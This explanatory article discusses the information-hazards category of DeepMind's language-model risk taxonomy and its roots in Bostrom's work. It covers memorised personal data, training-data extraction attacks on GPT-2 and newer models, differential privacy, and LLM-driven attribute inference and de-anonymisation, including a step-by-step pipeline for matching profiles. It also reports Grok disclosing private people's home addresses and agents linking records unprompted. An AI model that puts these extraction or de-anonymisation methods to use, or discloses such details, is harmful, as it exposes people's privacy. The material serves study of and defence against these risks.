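# Information hazards in Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of language model risks: private data, sensitive inferences and dangerous knowledge

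## What the information hazards category covers and what it takes from Bostrom

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment, which lets it write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. In June 2022, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, at an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

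The "information hazards" category covers harm caused by true information. For example, a model may give out someone's home address, correctly infer a person's religion from the way they write, or reveal a trade secret. The name and original definition come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways knowledge can cause harm, most of them unrelated to computers.

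Other researchers still build on the taxonomy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published AI risks, started from the 2022 version, partly because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in the review. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used the taxonomy when sorting real incidents.

### How a language model learns and writes

Developers train a language model by feeding it text in batches, usually text from the web and from books. After each batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control its predictions, so that the batch becomes a little more probable. The model treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) w₁ to w_T, and breaks the probability of the whole into a chain of smaller predictions:

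p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The model outputs only these probabilities. To produce text, a separate sampling step picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Always picking the most probable token often gives poor prose, so the sampler usually chooses among the more likely tokens with some randomness. A user's question, called the prompt, is the start of the sequence that the model continues. Developers can train the model further to steer its output, for instance towards helpful dialogue.

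The basic training objective raises the probability of a home address in the training text just as it does for a recipe, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that models without further correction tend to give high probability to whatever sensitive text their data contains. The objective does not distinguish true statements from false ones either. In their example, a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may then assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". This is a problem for a category limited to true statements, because the model produces true and false claims about people in the same way.

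### The three risks of the 2021 version

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the risk of "compromising privacy by leaking private information" with an invented exchange. A user asks for the address and phone number of Alice Talbot, who works at Facebook, and the model answers with a street address in San Jose that was in its training data. This can happen even to careful people, because someone else may have posted their details or an earlier data breach may have exposed them. The effects can match those of doxing, the malicious publication of a person's private details.

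The risk called "compromising privacy by correctly inferring private information" does not require the private fact to appear in the training data. The model works it out from other clues, such as the wording of a user's prompt, combined with patterns learned from data about other people. In an invented exchange illustrating this risk, the model concludes from posts and stated preferences that a politician often consults escort services and has two children whom they will not acknowledge in public.

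The remaining risk, "leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information", also covers both leaks and inferences, but of a different kind of content. In its invented exchange, a model discloses NASA's biggest security vulnerability after analysing a large body of documents. The content under this heading is somewhat varied, and includes military secrets, business secrets and a medical diagnosis that reaches a patient who has no one at hand to explain it.

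Weidinger and colleagues also label each risk "observed" if language models have already shown it, or "anticipated" if nobody has yet seen it but it seems likely enough to deserve attention. Only leaking private information counted as observed in 2021, chiefly because Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had recovered personal details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The evidence for sensitive inferences came from older programs that predicted traits such as age or political orientation from tweets. Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in the summer of 2021 and left out any harm that would need capabilities several years away, so the anticipated risks were fairly near-term.

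Although it makes little difference to Alice Talbot how a model came by her address, leaks and inferences are worth separating because they have different causes, and a remedy has to address the cause. A leak happens because the model acts as a "storage device" for its training data, and it can happen during any task. To reduce the risk, developers can remove private data before training or train with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the results only slightly.

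Neither step does much to prevent inferences. Deleting everything about a person from the training data leaves intact the patterns in other people's data that the model uses to draw its conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues tie this harm to particular uses, such as an employer or a surveillance agency relying on the model's guesses, and suggest preventing the model from making certain types of inference.

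The taxonomy places some privacy risks in other areas. A chatbot that wins a user's trust and draws out private information falls under human-computer interaction harms, and mass surveillance with the help of language models falls under malicious uses. Information hazards are distinct because a model's answer can hurt someone even when neither the designer nor the user intends harm or makes a mistake. The distinction from malicious uses is not always clear, though, because the 2021 examples of sensitive information include a user who wants to know which members of parliament would take a bribe.

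### What changed in 2022

The conference version is much shorter, and the information hazards area lost more than words.

| Risk in 2021 | Label in 2021 | Treatment in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking private information | Observed | Stays observed; the title now speaks of "sensitive information" |
| Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Stays anticipated; the title now speaks of "privacy or security" |
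| Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | Anticipated | Loses its heading; some of its content moves to the other two, the rest disappears |

Folding the third risk into the others blurred the line between leaking and inferring. A model that pieced together a military strategy would be making an inference, but the 2022 paper lists this risk under leaks. Under the same heading, the paper reports that Copilot, a coding assistant, had leaked working API keys, the credentials one program uses to access another. At least some leaks of security secrets had therefore gone from anticipated to observed within about a year.

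The definition also narrowed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues quoted Bostrom's definition in full, and their first examples were telling people how to avoid taxes, exploit someone or cover up a crime. Their 2022 definition still begins with true information but limits the hazard to the spread of "private or sensitive information". They dropped the tax and crime examples and kept trade secrets, diagnoses and private data, but they gave no test for what makes information sensitive.

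The 2022 version is wider in one respect. It treats a model's false inference as a risk in its own right, because the inference can do harm if people believe it, although the heading still reads "correctly inferring". The example is a wrong guess about a person's sexual orientation that others pass on or act upon. The 2021 version had already mentioned that people whom a system misclassifies may suffer discrimination just as those it classifies correctly do.

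### Bostrom's definition and his two ways of sorting

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where that information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He deliberately leaves out false information, such as a false report that a drug is safe, because its dangers are obvious and he wants to draw attention to ones that are easier to miss. He also excludes harm caused by words used as commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country.

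Two points about the definition often cause confusion, according to an explainer written for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk. First, information only has to pose a risk of harm, so a paper on a dangerous-looking technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. There should still be some specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise the term would cover all biological research. Second, the term covers harm to anyone, though people sometimes use it only for knowledge that hurts the person who acquires it. The most important cases usually involve harm to others.

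Bostrom sorts these hazards twice over. His first scheme goes by how the information travels, and has six modes:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard needs no details. The bare thought that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be enough for a capable team.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already known. An adversary faces countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search.
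- A template hazard lies in something to imitate, for instance a bad role model.
- A signalling hazard lies in what an act of communication gives away about the sender.
- An evocation hazard lies in the manner of telling, as when a vivid account stirs up feelings that a dry one would leave alone.

The second scheme classifies information hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an adversary or competitor, damage norms and markets, contribute to irrationality and error, or spoil valuable states of mind and activities. It can also do harm through information technology or technological development in general. A single disclosure can be classified under both schemes.

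This catalogue has no separate entry for privacy, but several of its hazards cover different parts of what people mean by the word. The *belief-constituted value hazard* applies if part of a person's well-being consists in what people know or do not know. On this view, strangers who learn a private fact about someone wrong that person even if they never act on it. The *embarrassment hazard* covers the distress and loss of reputation that follow when embarrassing facts come out.

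The third place is the *information infrastructure misuse hazard*, where a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a state database about citizens. Even people who trust the government that builds it may fear a later government that inherits it. He extends the worry to private firms such as Google that hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people, and imagines a twenty-first-century Stalin searching through emails and search queries that people wrote before he came to power. Alice Talbot's case would also fit a simpler type, the *enemy hazard*, if the person asking for her address were a stalker. Bostrom illustrates this type with a burglar who knows when the owner will be home.

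A language model that gives out someone's address belongs with Bostrom's *information system hazards*. His *artificial intelligence hazards* are threats that come from a program's own cognitive powers, such as a superintelligence that talks its way out of confinement and takes control of machinery, and Weidinger and colleagues expressly leave superintelligence aside. The difference between leaking and inferring private data partly reappears within information system hazards. A model that profiles people on request does what its operator wants, so this is a case of misuse. A leak looks more like a malfunction, but training also rewards a model for reproducing training text. Bostrom describes a similar borderline case, a badly designed email program that makes it too easy to send a reply to one's entire contact list. He finds it unclear whether such a program is working to specification, and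 debatable how to divide the blame between designer and user.

### Four cases

A model that gives sound advice on avoiding tax shows how the two notions differ. Bostrom's definition covers the advice if it enables someone to do harm, and the 2021 version includes it as an example of an information hazard. The 2022 definition excludes it because tax rules are public and concern no one in particular, so the advice is neither private nor, on any ordinary reading, sensitive. If the user means to cheat, the case might fall under malicious uses instead.

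Weidinger and colleagues (2022) count the release of personal data as a privacy leak even when the data is already public. The GPT-2 leaks they cite consisted of phone numbers and email addresses that were already on the web. Such a leak arguably reveals nothing new, but it can fall under what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because he thinks that repeating public information can do harm. This applies only if the repetition makes the information more noticeable, or easier to find, to somebody who might misuse it. A model that prints a stranger's number in the middle of unrelated text, for a reader who ignores it, has hardly raised anyone's risk, but the taxonomy still counts this as a leak.

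Bostrom's notion of an information hazard and Weidinger et al.'s both cover a diagnosis given without support. Bostrom would class it as a *psychological reaction hazard*, which is harm through sadness or shock. He gives the example of a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives late, she dies in peace. He adds that this does not settle whether she would be better off not knowing, since one may think a life is worse if the person living it doesn't know what matters most in it. Weidinger et al. raised a similar concern in 2021. A doctor who breaks bad news can also offer support and explain the next steps, and a patient who hears it without that support may suffer more severe distress.

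Telling patients their own diagnosis compromises neither privacy nor security, since the person who learns the fact is the person it concerns. The case therefore does not clearly fit the 2022 version of the taxonomy. The introduction to the area still mentions the distress that a diagnosis can cause, but the two remaining headings cover only privacy and security.

**A false claim about someone's sexuality** is the hardest of the four cases to fit to Bostrom's definition. It fails his condition that the information be true, yet the 2022 version includes it. Treating the fact that a model made the claim as the harmful information would not solve this, because it is always true that somebody stated a given falsehood, so the truth condition would exclude nothing. One of Bostrom's examples could be used to support that argument. A believer who takes a scripture as literal truth correctly learns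 that it contains an instruction to drink sea water. This information is true and harms him only in combination with his false belief. Similarly, it may be true that a model classified a man as gay, and an employer who wrongly trusts the model may act on it.

Incorrect inferences about a person fit more naturally in the taxonomy's misinformation area, which deals with false beliefs that a model causes, but there is a good practical reason to keep them next to correct inferences. Both arise through the same mechanism and lead to the same discrimination, and neither employers nor developers can usually tell which guesses are right. A safeguard that stopped only correct inferences would be impossible to build and would leave misclassified people unprotected.

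The group later dropped the restriction to true information. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, renamed the area "Information & Safety Harms" and defined it as covering "leaking, reproducing, generating or inferring sensitive, private, or hazardous information". The word "hazardous" makes it clear again that the area includes dangerous knowledge. They also surveyed the tests that researchers had applied to generative AI systems up to October 2023 and found that this was one of the three areas where tests were most lacking.

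### Whether to do anything about it

Bostrom writes that in many cases "the best response is no response". The benefits of information may exceed its harms by so much that society gathers and spreads too little of it, even after allowing for the hazards, and ignorance has its own dangers. When a response is needed, he prefers milder measures to suppression, such as putting less effort into discovering certain things, supplying more information where partial knowledge is the danger, or choosing a better format and setting for it. He notes that secrecy has often served the interests of insiders, and that clumsy censorship draws attention to what it hides. His paper ends by describing two opposed attitudes without choosing between them. One is to steer research away from some subjects, and the other is to stay committed to free inquiry whatever harm it occasionally does.

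Unlike Bostrom, Weidinger and colleagues start from the view that an observed risk "needs a mitigation strategy", and they put much of the responsibility on the organisations that build the models. But they share Bostrom's unease when they turn from personal data to sensitive information in general. They point out that transparency can protect people as well as expose them, and that the ethics of secrecy in national security, trade and science has long been disputed. They doubt that simple solutions can work "without introducing new forms of censorship or rendering useful information inaccessible". The section on information hazards in the 2022 version omits this warning and points to algorithmic solutions and responsible release of models. That version's definition no longer covers information such as tax advice, which reduces the scope for mistaken censorship, but it still covers trade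 secrets and other sensitive information.

Part of the disagreement comes from who discloses the information. Bostrom mostly has in mind people and institutions that can decide whether to share a particular piece of information. Researchers who publish a dataset can do the same. Weidinger and colleagues recommend that these researchers weigh the ethics of each case, but suspect that such fine control is not possible for information that leaks from a language model. A developer has to set the rules before knowing who will ask or why, so a model that refuses to give Alice Talbot's address to a stalker may also refuse it to an old friend.

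## Leaking private data that a model has memorised

A language model can leak Alice Talbot's address only if training has stored it in the model's parameters. Training encourages memorisation because it aims to reduce the loss. For a single document w, the loss is −log p(w), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, so the loss falls as that probability rises. A model that had memorised the next token at every point in its training data would therefore have almost the lowest possible loss. In practice the data is far too large to memorise in full, and until about 2020 the prevailing view was that large models memorised hardly any particular text.

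This view rested on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training texts than on new ones. Overfitted models do leak training data. Large language models barely overfit, because developers train them on huge collections with duplicates removed, and often go through the data only once. OpenAI went through GPT-2's data about twelve times, and the loss on training text was still only about 10% lower than on new text. But that gap is an average, and it hardly changes if a model has memorised one document in ten thousand. The model could still leak private details from that document.

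### What GPT-2 had memorised

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, searched for such documents in the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 GB of web text. They chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons, since the model and the source of its data were already public.

They first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, a third of them starting from a few words of web text. Then they had to work out which samples contained memorised text. Picking the samples to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability worked badly, because the model also gives high probability to trivial text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one repeated phrase. So they compared GPT-2's score with a reference, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or a file-compression program. For example, a compression program can't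 shorten a random serial number much, so if GPT-2 gives every character a high probability, the number was probably in its training data.

Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 high-ranking samples from each combination. They searched the web for these 1,800 samples, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained verbatim training text, including 67% of the samples from the best combination.

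Most of the 604 memorised samples were harmless things like news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 contained people's names outside of news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. One sample included a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 also spliced unrelated memorised texts together, which can turn memorised facts into a false and very damaging claim. In one sample, it described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but attributed it to a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando.

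Carlini and colleagues defined *k-eidetic memorisation* to grade how serious each case was. A model has k-eidetically memorised a string if some prompt makes the string its most likely continuation and the string appears in at most k training documents. If a model can reproduce a phone number that appears ten times on one web page and nowhere else, it has memorised the number with k = 1. A standard software licence appears in thousands of documents, so k is large and reproducing the licence doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

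The definition counts documents and ignores repetition within them, so some of the results sound more alarming than they are. GPT-2 reproduced a random string of 87 characters that appeared in only one document, but ten times within it. In a separate test with web links from one page, the largest GPT-2 produced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none of the links, an early sign that larger models memorise more.

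Weidinger and colleagues cite this study for the estimate that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's samples were verbatim copies of training text. The figure is 604 divided by 600,000. Carlini and colleagues call it an "extremely loose lower bound" because they inspected only 1,800 samples and left out near-duplicates. They also say only that these samples contain memorised text, not that they are copied in full. For personal data, the corresponding minimum is about one in 19,000, based on the 32 samples with contact details.

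### Telling a leak from a good guess

A model may correctly complete a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the ending is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that researchers should also test the model on similar text it has never seen, and count as memorisation only what exceeds that baseline.

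They tried this on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 exactly.

| | Rate | Passages out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 377 |
| Rate expected from unseen passages | 1.84% | about 92 |
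| Difference | 5.70% | about 285 |

The 1.84% match rate for unseen text is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training text, so about 24% of the apparent extractions are matches the test would find even in text the model could not have memorised. The comparison doesn't show which of the 377 matches are false. With 50-token endings, the rates fell to 0.74% for training text and 0.04% for unseen text. Even 0.04% is too high, because it came from a single "unseen" passage that was actually in the training data.

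This is awkward for research on personal data, because a birthday or an email address is only a few tokens long. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a text is to guess, which is what matters. Carlini and colleagues found 21 random number sequences in GPT-2's output with at least 50 bits of entropy, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Researchers hardly need a control group to show that the model memorised these, but they do need one for an email address made up of someone's name and employer, which a model might guess.

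A model can also memorise text that it is very unlikely to output. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They propose calling text "extractable" only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

### Personal data in newer models

The best-controlled evidence on personal details comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text with made-up biographies inserted. Each biography listed nine details, such as a name, a nationality and a birthday. The number of times each biography appeared, from 0 to 256, was chosen at random, so those that never appeared serve as a comparison group.

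After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained most of the person's other details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. Someone asking for Alice Talbot's address is closer to the name-only case, since they know little more than her name and where she works. However, models trained on differently worded versions of a biography did better on name-only questions than models trained on identical copies, at least when there were many versions. People whom many websites describe in different words may therefore be more exposed than the first results suggest.

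Wei and colleagues also found two ways of reducing the risk. When they trained the model on five times as much text, it memorised data repeated the same number of times less strongly. And if the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. Adding more text is easier to apply, because a developer must identify sensitive data before putting it early in training.

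In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026), Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures and told it not to search the internet. They report a leak rate of 100% for birthdays, 58% for email addresses and 54% for home addresses. The birthday figure is weak evidence of a privacy problem, since many of the birthdays are on Wikipedia. For email and home addresses, the study counted a leak when the model gave a "consistent" answer. A model can give the same wrong address every time, so those rates may include wrong addresses.

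Ha and colleagues propose a remedy called Whiteout, which trains the model on about ten samples containing a false birthday or address, until it gives the false detail instead of the real one. This protects the person but teaches the model a falsehood. The method also works on other facts. With five samples, Ha and colleagues made the model say that the White House is in Salt Lake City.

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) studied whether models still leak memorised personal data when the language changes. They gave seven open models English web passages that stopped just before a Twitter handle, email address or phone number. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 completed 329 of 4,695 email addresses correctly (7%) and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (13%).

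Given the passages translated into French, German, Italian or Spanish, the models still leaked up to 91.4% as many handles as in English, 69.2% as many email addresses and 28.6% as many phone numbers. A filter that works only in English would miss many of these leaks. But these are raw counts, and handles and email addresses often resemble their owner's name, so the models may have guessed some of them correctly in any language. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and their count fell the most. Rewording the English passages reduced leaks of handles and email addresses more than translating them faithfully did, leaving only a quarter to a third.

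### Lee Luda and Grok

Nazare and colleagues note that earlier researchers had also extracted training data from commercial models. Weidinger and colleagues cite the case of Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab. In ordinary use, it disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a class-action lawsuit followed. The company had also uploaded a model to the code-sharing site GitHub along with data that exposed personal information, so the case isn't purely one of memorisation. The company was later fined for collecting user data without consent, which would have been wrong even if the chatbot had never repeated any of it.

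Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, seems to match the Alice Talbot example even more closely. In December 2025 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that colleagues at the news site Futurism had asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. It gave a correct current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned somebody else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

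Grok had probably looked most of this up. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that at least some of the addresses in the published screenshots are credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. The lists of namesakes also look like results from a people-search site. A few addresses could still have come from the model's parameters, and a test with web search switched off would have helped to distinguish those from the ones Grok looked up.

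Looking information up while answering is called retrieval, and the taxonomy has no place for it. Its 2022 definition covers information that is present in the training data or that a model can infer from it. An address on a web page that the chatbot opens a second before answering need not be either. As with leaks and inferences, the remedy depends on the route:

| How the chatbot gets the address | Effect of removing it from the training data | Effect of taking down the web page |
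|---|---|---|
| Leak of memorised text | Prevents the leak in models trained afterwards | None on a model that has already memorised it |
| Inference from other clues | Little | Little, if the clues remain |
| Retrieval | None | Stops it, unless other copies remain online |

GPT-2 illustrates the first row, as it reproduced text that had since disappeared from its original web page. The last row is illustrated by a case from May 2026, when the reporter Matt Novak found that ChatGPT would give out his phone number and a former address, apparently from a PDF of a public-records request he had made ten years earlier. Grok refused to give him the number, so one test doesn't reliably predict how a chatbot will behave in another.

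Sometimes nobody can tell how a chatbot obtained the private information it discloses. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026) describes how the two chatbots gave customers a Spanish engineer's number as if it belonged to pharmacies and other businesses. He received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months, and experts were still investigating the source of the error.

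### Can public data leak?

The addresses Grok gave out were already for sale online, and Carlini and colleagues could confirm GPT-2's memorised text by searching for it on the web. If privacy means secrecy, one may rightly object that a model can't leak what anyone can already find, and that the study of GPT-2 exposed no secrets.

The usual reply relies on *contextual integrity*, the view that moving information out of the setting in which someone shared it violates their privacy, even if the information was never secret. The person whose five contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them for people interested in a software project, and they are out of place in any other conversation. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, add that much publicly available text was never intended for a general audience. Some people post others'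 details to harm them, and many social media posts are meant only for acquaintances.

Sherman makes a more practical argument, that the harm depends on how much easier the model makes the search. Someone who wants an address from a paper record has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government office and perhaps wait. A data broker's website requires only a name and a few dollars. A chatbot can remove even the need to know which website to use, and Grok made the search a good deal easier.

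Contextual integrity explains why the taxonomy counts GPT-2's output as a leak, but it is hard to turn into a rule for developers because the text of a web page rarely shows who its author meant to read it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use, which would exclude a large part of current training data.

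### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the question of what is private by limiting the influence of every record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record may change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without Alice Talbot's web page would give out her phone number by luck one time in a million. If training with the page satisfies ε = 1, the chance rises to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the limit rises to about 0.3%, so a genuine guarantee can still be fairly weak.

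In the standard method, the training program computes an adjustment for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The cap limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides what remains of it. But the method makes it harder for the model to learn anything rare, and it slows training.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one record. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob discusses it with Charlie, her secret is in Bob's messages as well as her own. Brown and colleagues use a similar example to argue that differential privacy protects records with clear boundaries, while people's secrets are spread across many records. Web pages have the same problem, since a phone number may appear on several of them and the privacy guarantee weakens with each copy.

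In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues warned that differentially private training might be impractical for text scraped from the web. In their 2022 version, they wrote that developers had used it only to fine-tune small models, and that nobody had established whether it was suitable for training a model from scratch on large amounts of web text. Google has since trained VaultGemma from scratch this way, releasing it in September 2025 as what it called the most capable differentially private language model. But Ha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as one of several smaller research models, and think mainstream developers are unlikely to follow because of the cost and the loss of accuracy.

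In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 20 billion parameters on artificial medical records, planting an invented drug name in some of them as a secret. Differential privacy with ε = 8 reduced leakage, even for secrets that appeared 64 times, which is more than its mathematical guarantee covers. However, it made the models substantially worse at predicting new records. Removing names and addresses did little to prevent leakage, because a drug name is not an identifier. Zhao and colleagues got a better balance between privacy and accuracy by having another language model rewrite each record and replace its unusual details with fictional ones, though this method has no mathematical guarantee.

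## Inferring private facts about a person from other clues

Removing Alice Talbot's address from the training data prevents a model from leaking it, but the model may still be able to work out roughly where she lives from clues in her own writing. This is possible because the model has learned from other people's text which facts tend to go together, such as dialect words and regions.

Suppose a user of an American forum writes on different days that the sidewalk was "slippy", that they took the incline down to dinner, and that their cousin's wedding had a cookie table. None of these remarks names a city, but together they suggest Pittsburgh. "Slippy" is common in western Pennsylvania, few American cities still have an incline (a cable railway up a hillside), and the cookie table is a wedding custom in and around Pittsburgh. A model trained on thousands of posts by Pittsburghers can infer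 the city from these remarks, even if its training data included nothing by this person.

Together, such clues can reveal much more than any one of them. Suppose one user in 150 lives in Pittsburgh, and each remark is 20 times as likely to come from a Pittsburgher as from anyone else. One remark raises the probability that the user lives in Pittsburgh to only about 12%. If the remarks are otherwise independent, all three multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. The odds rise from 1:149 to 8,000:149, a probability of about 98%.

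Predicting a person's trait from other clues is called *attribute inference*. Linking an anonymous text or account to a real person is called *re-identification*.

### Traits from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first broad test of attribute inference with general-purpose language models. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled them by hand for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They gave each user's comments to nine models and asked for up to three guesses per trait.

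GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It scored 86.2% for location, although it had to name the place without a list of options. The human labellers took about 112 hours. Unlike the models, they could use search engines and see which Reddit forum a comment came from. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the job 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

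These figures measure agreement with the labellers, who didn't know the users and had to infer the traits. If the labellers and the model made the same wrong guess, the test counted it as a success. The test also left out any label the labellers were unsure of, so accuracy is probably lower for people who reveal less about themselves.

Staab and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the comments, apart from a few common quotations and web links, so the models were inferring the private facts. Weidinger and colleagues had labelled this risk "anticipated" in both 2021 and 2022, and it had now been observed. Developers had hardly begun to apply the remedy Weidinger and colleagues proposed, which was to prevent models from making certain inferences. Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals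 may have been reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence.

### From traits to names

A few ordinary traits can single someone out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and ZIP code together identify 87% of the US population.

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can go all the way to a name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and identifying links. They then gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can run web searches and choose its next step. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and otherwise gave no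 name. Two measures describe this result:

recall = correct names / people to be named = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

Recall measures how many people an attack identifies, and precision measures how often the names it produces are correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and may reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent did less well on a set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. It named 9 of 33 scientists, apparently correctly, and gave two more names that conflicted with the transcripts. The researchers had no confirmed identities to check against, so they judged the matches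 themselves.

It is also hard to tell how much of the agent's success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate matching pipeline with no web search, which had to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News:

1. A language model summarises what each person's text reveals about them.
2. A program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
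3. A cheap language model picks the best candidate, and a stronger one compares it with the profile.
4. The stronger model rates its confidence, and the program discards any match below a chosen threshold.

Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. With the threshold set for 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, compared with 4.4% for the similarity search without the later reasoning and 0.1% for an older method without language models.

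Every LinkedIn profile in this test had a matching account, which a real attacker can't count on. Let π be the share of people who have an account in the pool. Let T be the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, and M the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without an account for whom it names one anyway. Then

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

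If an attack has T = 45%, M = 0.5% and F = 1%, 99% of its answers are right when everyone has an account in the pool, but only 31% are right when one person in a hundred does. The attacker can compensate with a stricter threshold. In a test on Reddit accounts that Lermen and colleagues had split in two, recall at 90% precision was still about 9% when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

### Old attacks with less expertise

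Researchers showed in the 2000s that they could re-identify people by matching anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to named accounts on the film site IMDb. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) repeated a version of this attack with AI agents. An agent received a few of one user's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records.

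In the sparsest setting, with only two films, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the classical method. Language models did not always do better. Claude 4.5 reached 53.3% in the same setting, the classical method reached 60.2% when it allowed larger differences in dates, and with eight films every method got at least 97%. The bigger change is that the task now requires less expertise, since the classical method needed hand-designed rules for weighing rare films and close dates, while the agents needed only general instructions in plain English.

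Ko and colleagues also found that agents linked records without being asked. In one task, a user supplies two tables of ten records with one person in common and asks whether customers who write reviews spend more. Across tasks of this kind, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77% of the time and GPT-5 did so 13% of the time. When instructed to protect privacy, they did so 7% and 0% of the time, but the agents completed the task somewhat less often. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary office data because the tables are tiny and always contain exactly one match. But the result fits the information hazards category particularly well because the user means no harm.

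*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) addressed the lack of answer keys by generating 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The best models identified 47–48% of these people. Everyone in the sample had a public presence online, so the figure does not apply to the general population.

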